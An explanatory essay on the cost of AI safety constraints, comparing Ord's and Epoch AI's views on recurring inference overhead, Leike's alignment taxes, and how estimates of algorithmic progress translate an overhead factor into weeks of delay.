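If a developer has already trained its model and can't obtain more processors, a 20% overhead means that it can serve only 83% as many queries. Its loss is then the value of the queries it turns away, which may be much greater than the price of the missing compute. Over a longer period, it can adjust training as well. In a model by Epoch AI, output is proportional to inference compute multiplied by training compute raised to the power e. At e = 1, using 9.5% more of each raises output by 20%, which is enough to restore the lost queries.

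Raw FLOP may also be a poor measure of how much work the available hardware can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth at the faster rate would offset a 20% overhead in about six weeks, although a competitor without the constraint would benefit from the same growth.

### The dispute over recurring costs

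Ord considers inference costs a lasting burden. Developers pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, so the cost "can't be made up in volume", and he expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to require still longer reasoning.

AI companies have resembled software companies, with large initial costs and a low cost for each additional customer. Ord expects the cost of serving each customer to rise as inference grows, which may allow smaller companies to compete. A safety overhead would then affect prices more. A 20% overhead on inference raises a company's total spending per customer by 6% if inference makes up 30% of that spending, and by 16% if it makes up 80%.

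Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, an AI system can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The decline comes from smaller models that match older large ones, more concise reasoning, more efficient software and better processors. On FrontierMath problems, the cost of a 27% score fell about threefold in eight months.

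Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. Ord argues in a companion essay on agents, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that the cost of completing tasks may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks agents can do. Epoch AI objects that every model in that analysis was among the most capable when it came out, so the data can't show how much cheaper the same capability became afterwards. Both trends can hold at once, with the hardest feasible task getting more expensive while any particular task gets cheaper.

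Epoch AI also gives reasons the decline could slow. Models below some size may not work well as general agents. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks, so the measured savings may be larger than the real ones.

Falling prices reduce the dollar cost of a safety constraint but not necessarily its percentage overhead. If the constrained and unconstrained systems both become ten times cheaper, A still adds 20%. At Epoch AI's rates, a user of the constrained system waits four to six weeks longer for any given price. Whether this matters depends on whether the user compares the system's price with last year's or with a competitor's today. Ord's concern is therefore more relevant in a competitive market, and Epoch AI's reply is more relevant to whether people can afford safe systems at all.

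Some constraints block improvements that make inference cheaper. Suppose the price of a capability falls tenfold in a year, twofold from shorter reasoning and fivefold from everything else. A developer that has to keep the reasoning long gets only the fivefold reduction, so its overhead doubles from r = 1.2 to 2.4, and after a second such year it is 4.8. The overhead of refusal checks has fallen, since Anthropic cut the compute for its classifiers faster than the compute for the models they guard. A developer therefore has to forecast each constraint's overhead separately.

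The recurring overhead matters much less when the total amount of work is small, as with AI systems that do alignment research. Leike suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable for them, because they don't compete for customers. Suppose this research would normally take 0.1% as much compute as developing the next model. A hundredfold overhead raises that to 10%. At e = 1, the formula r^e converts the same overhead into a hundredfold increase in training compute, but a developer would simply run the extra inference instead. If the research would normally take 1%, the hundredfold overhead makes it use as much compute as developing the new model.

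Leike adds the condition that the tax must not grow much from one generation of models to the next, or the taxes will compound. He also considers a case where researchers need to find a solution to alignment only once. The tax then matters only if it makes the total cost of the search exceed what humanity could raise in time.

### Algorithmic progress and conversion into time

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

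A penalty stated in FLOP should therefore include a date. A factor such as 1.2 is more stable because it compares two systems built with the same methods. It can still change if new algorithms alter the exchange rate or make a safety method less damaging.

A factor's equivalent in time is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. With a sixfold yearly gain, a factor of 1.2 is equivalent to log 1.2 / log 6, or 0.10 years, about five weeks. B's factor of 1.18 is equivalent to nearly five weeks. For e between 0.5 and 1.5, A is equivalent to between three and eight weeks.

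Other estimates of progress differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At the other extreme, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. A critic replied that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

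| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time equivalent of a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 15 weeks |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 5 weeks |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 60 | 2 weeks |

These estimates measure different things. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, far less than frontier models use. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, help more at larger scales, so an estimate from small models could be too low for large ones. In that case, the time equivalent of a safety penalty would be too long.

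Outsiders may also be wrong about how much compute developers use. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outside estimates of the company's training compute are generally too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the most capable models could still have taken more. Errors in outside estimates carry over to any exchange rate based on them.

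A time equivalent is a constant delay as long as the factor and the rate of progress stay the same. A developer with a training equivalent of 1.2 would remain about five weeks behind an otherwise identical competitor. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. The same factor would then correspond to fewer weeks, but each week would bring a larger improvement.

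The delay grows if a constraint slows the research itself. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses compute that its internal research agents could otherwise use. If such a measure slowed algorithmic progress by 5%, a developer would improve its efficiency 5.5-fold in a year instead of sixfold. It would need 9% more training compute than its competitor after one year and 20% more after two, even if the overhead on each query stayed the same.
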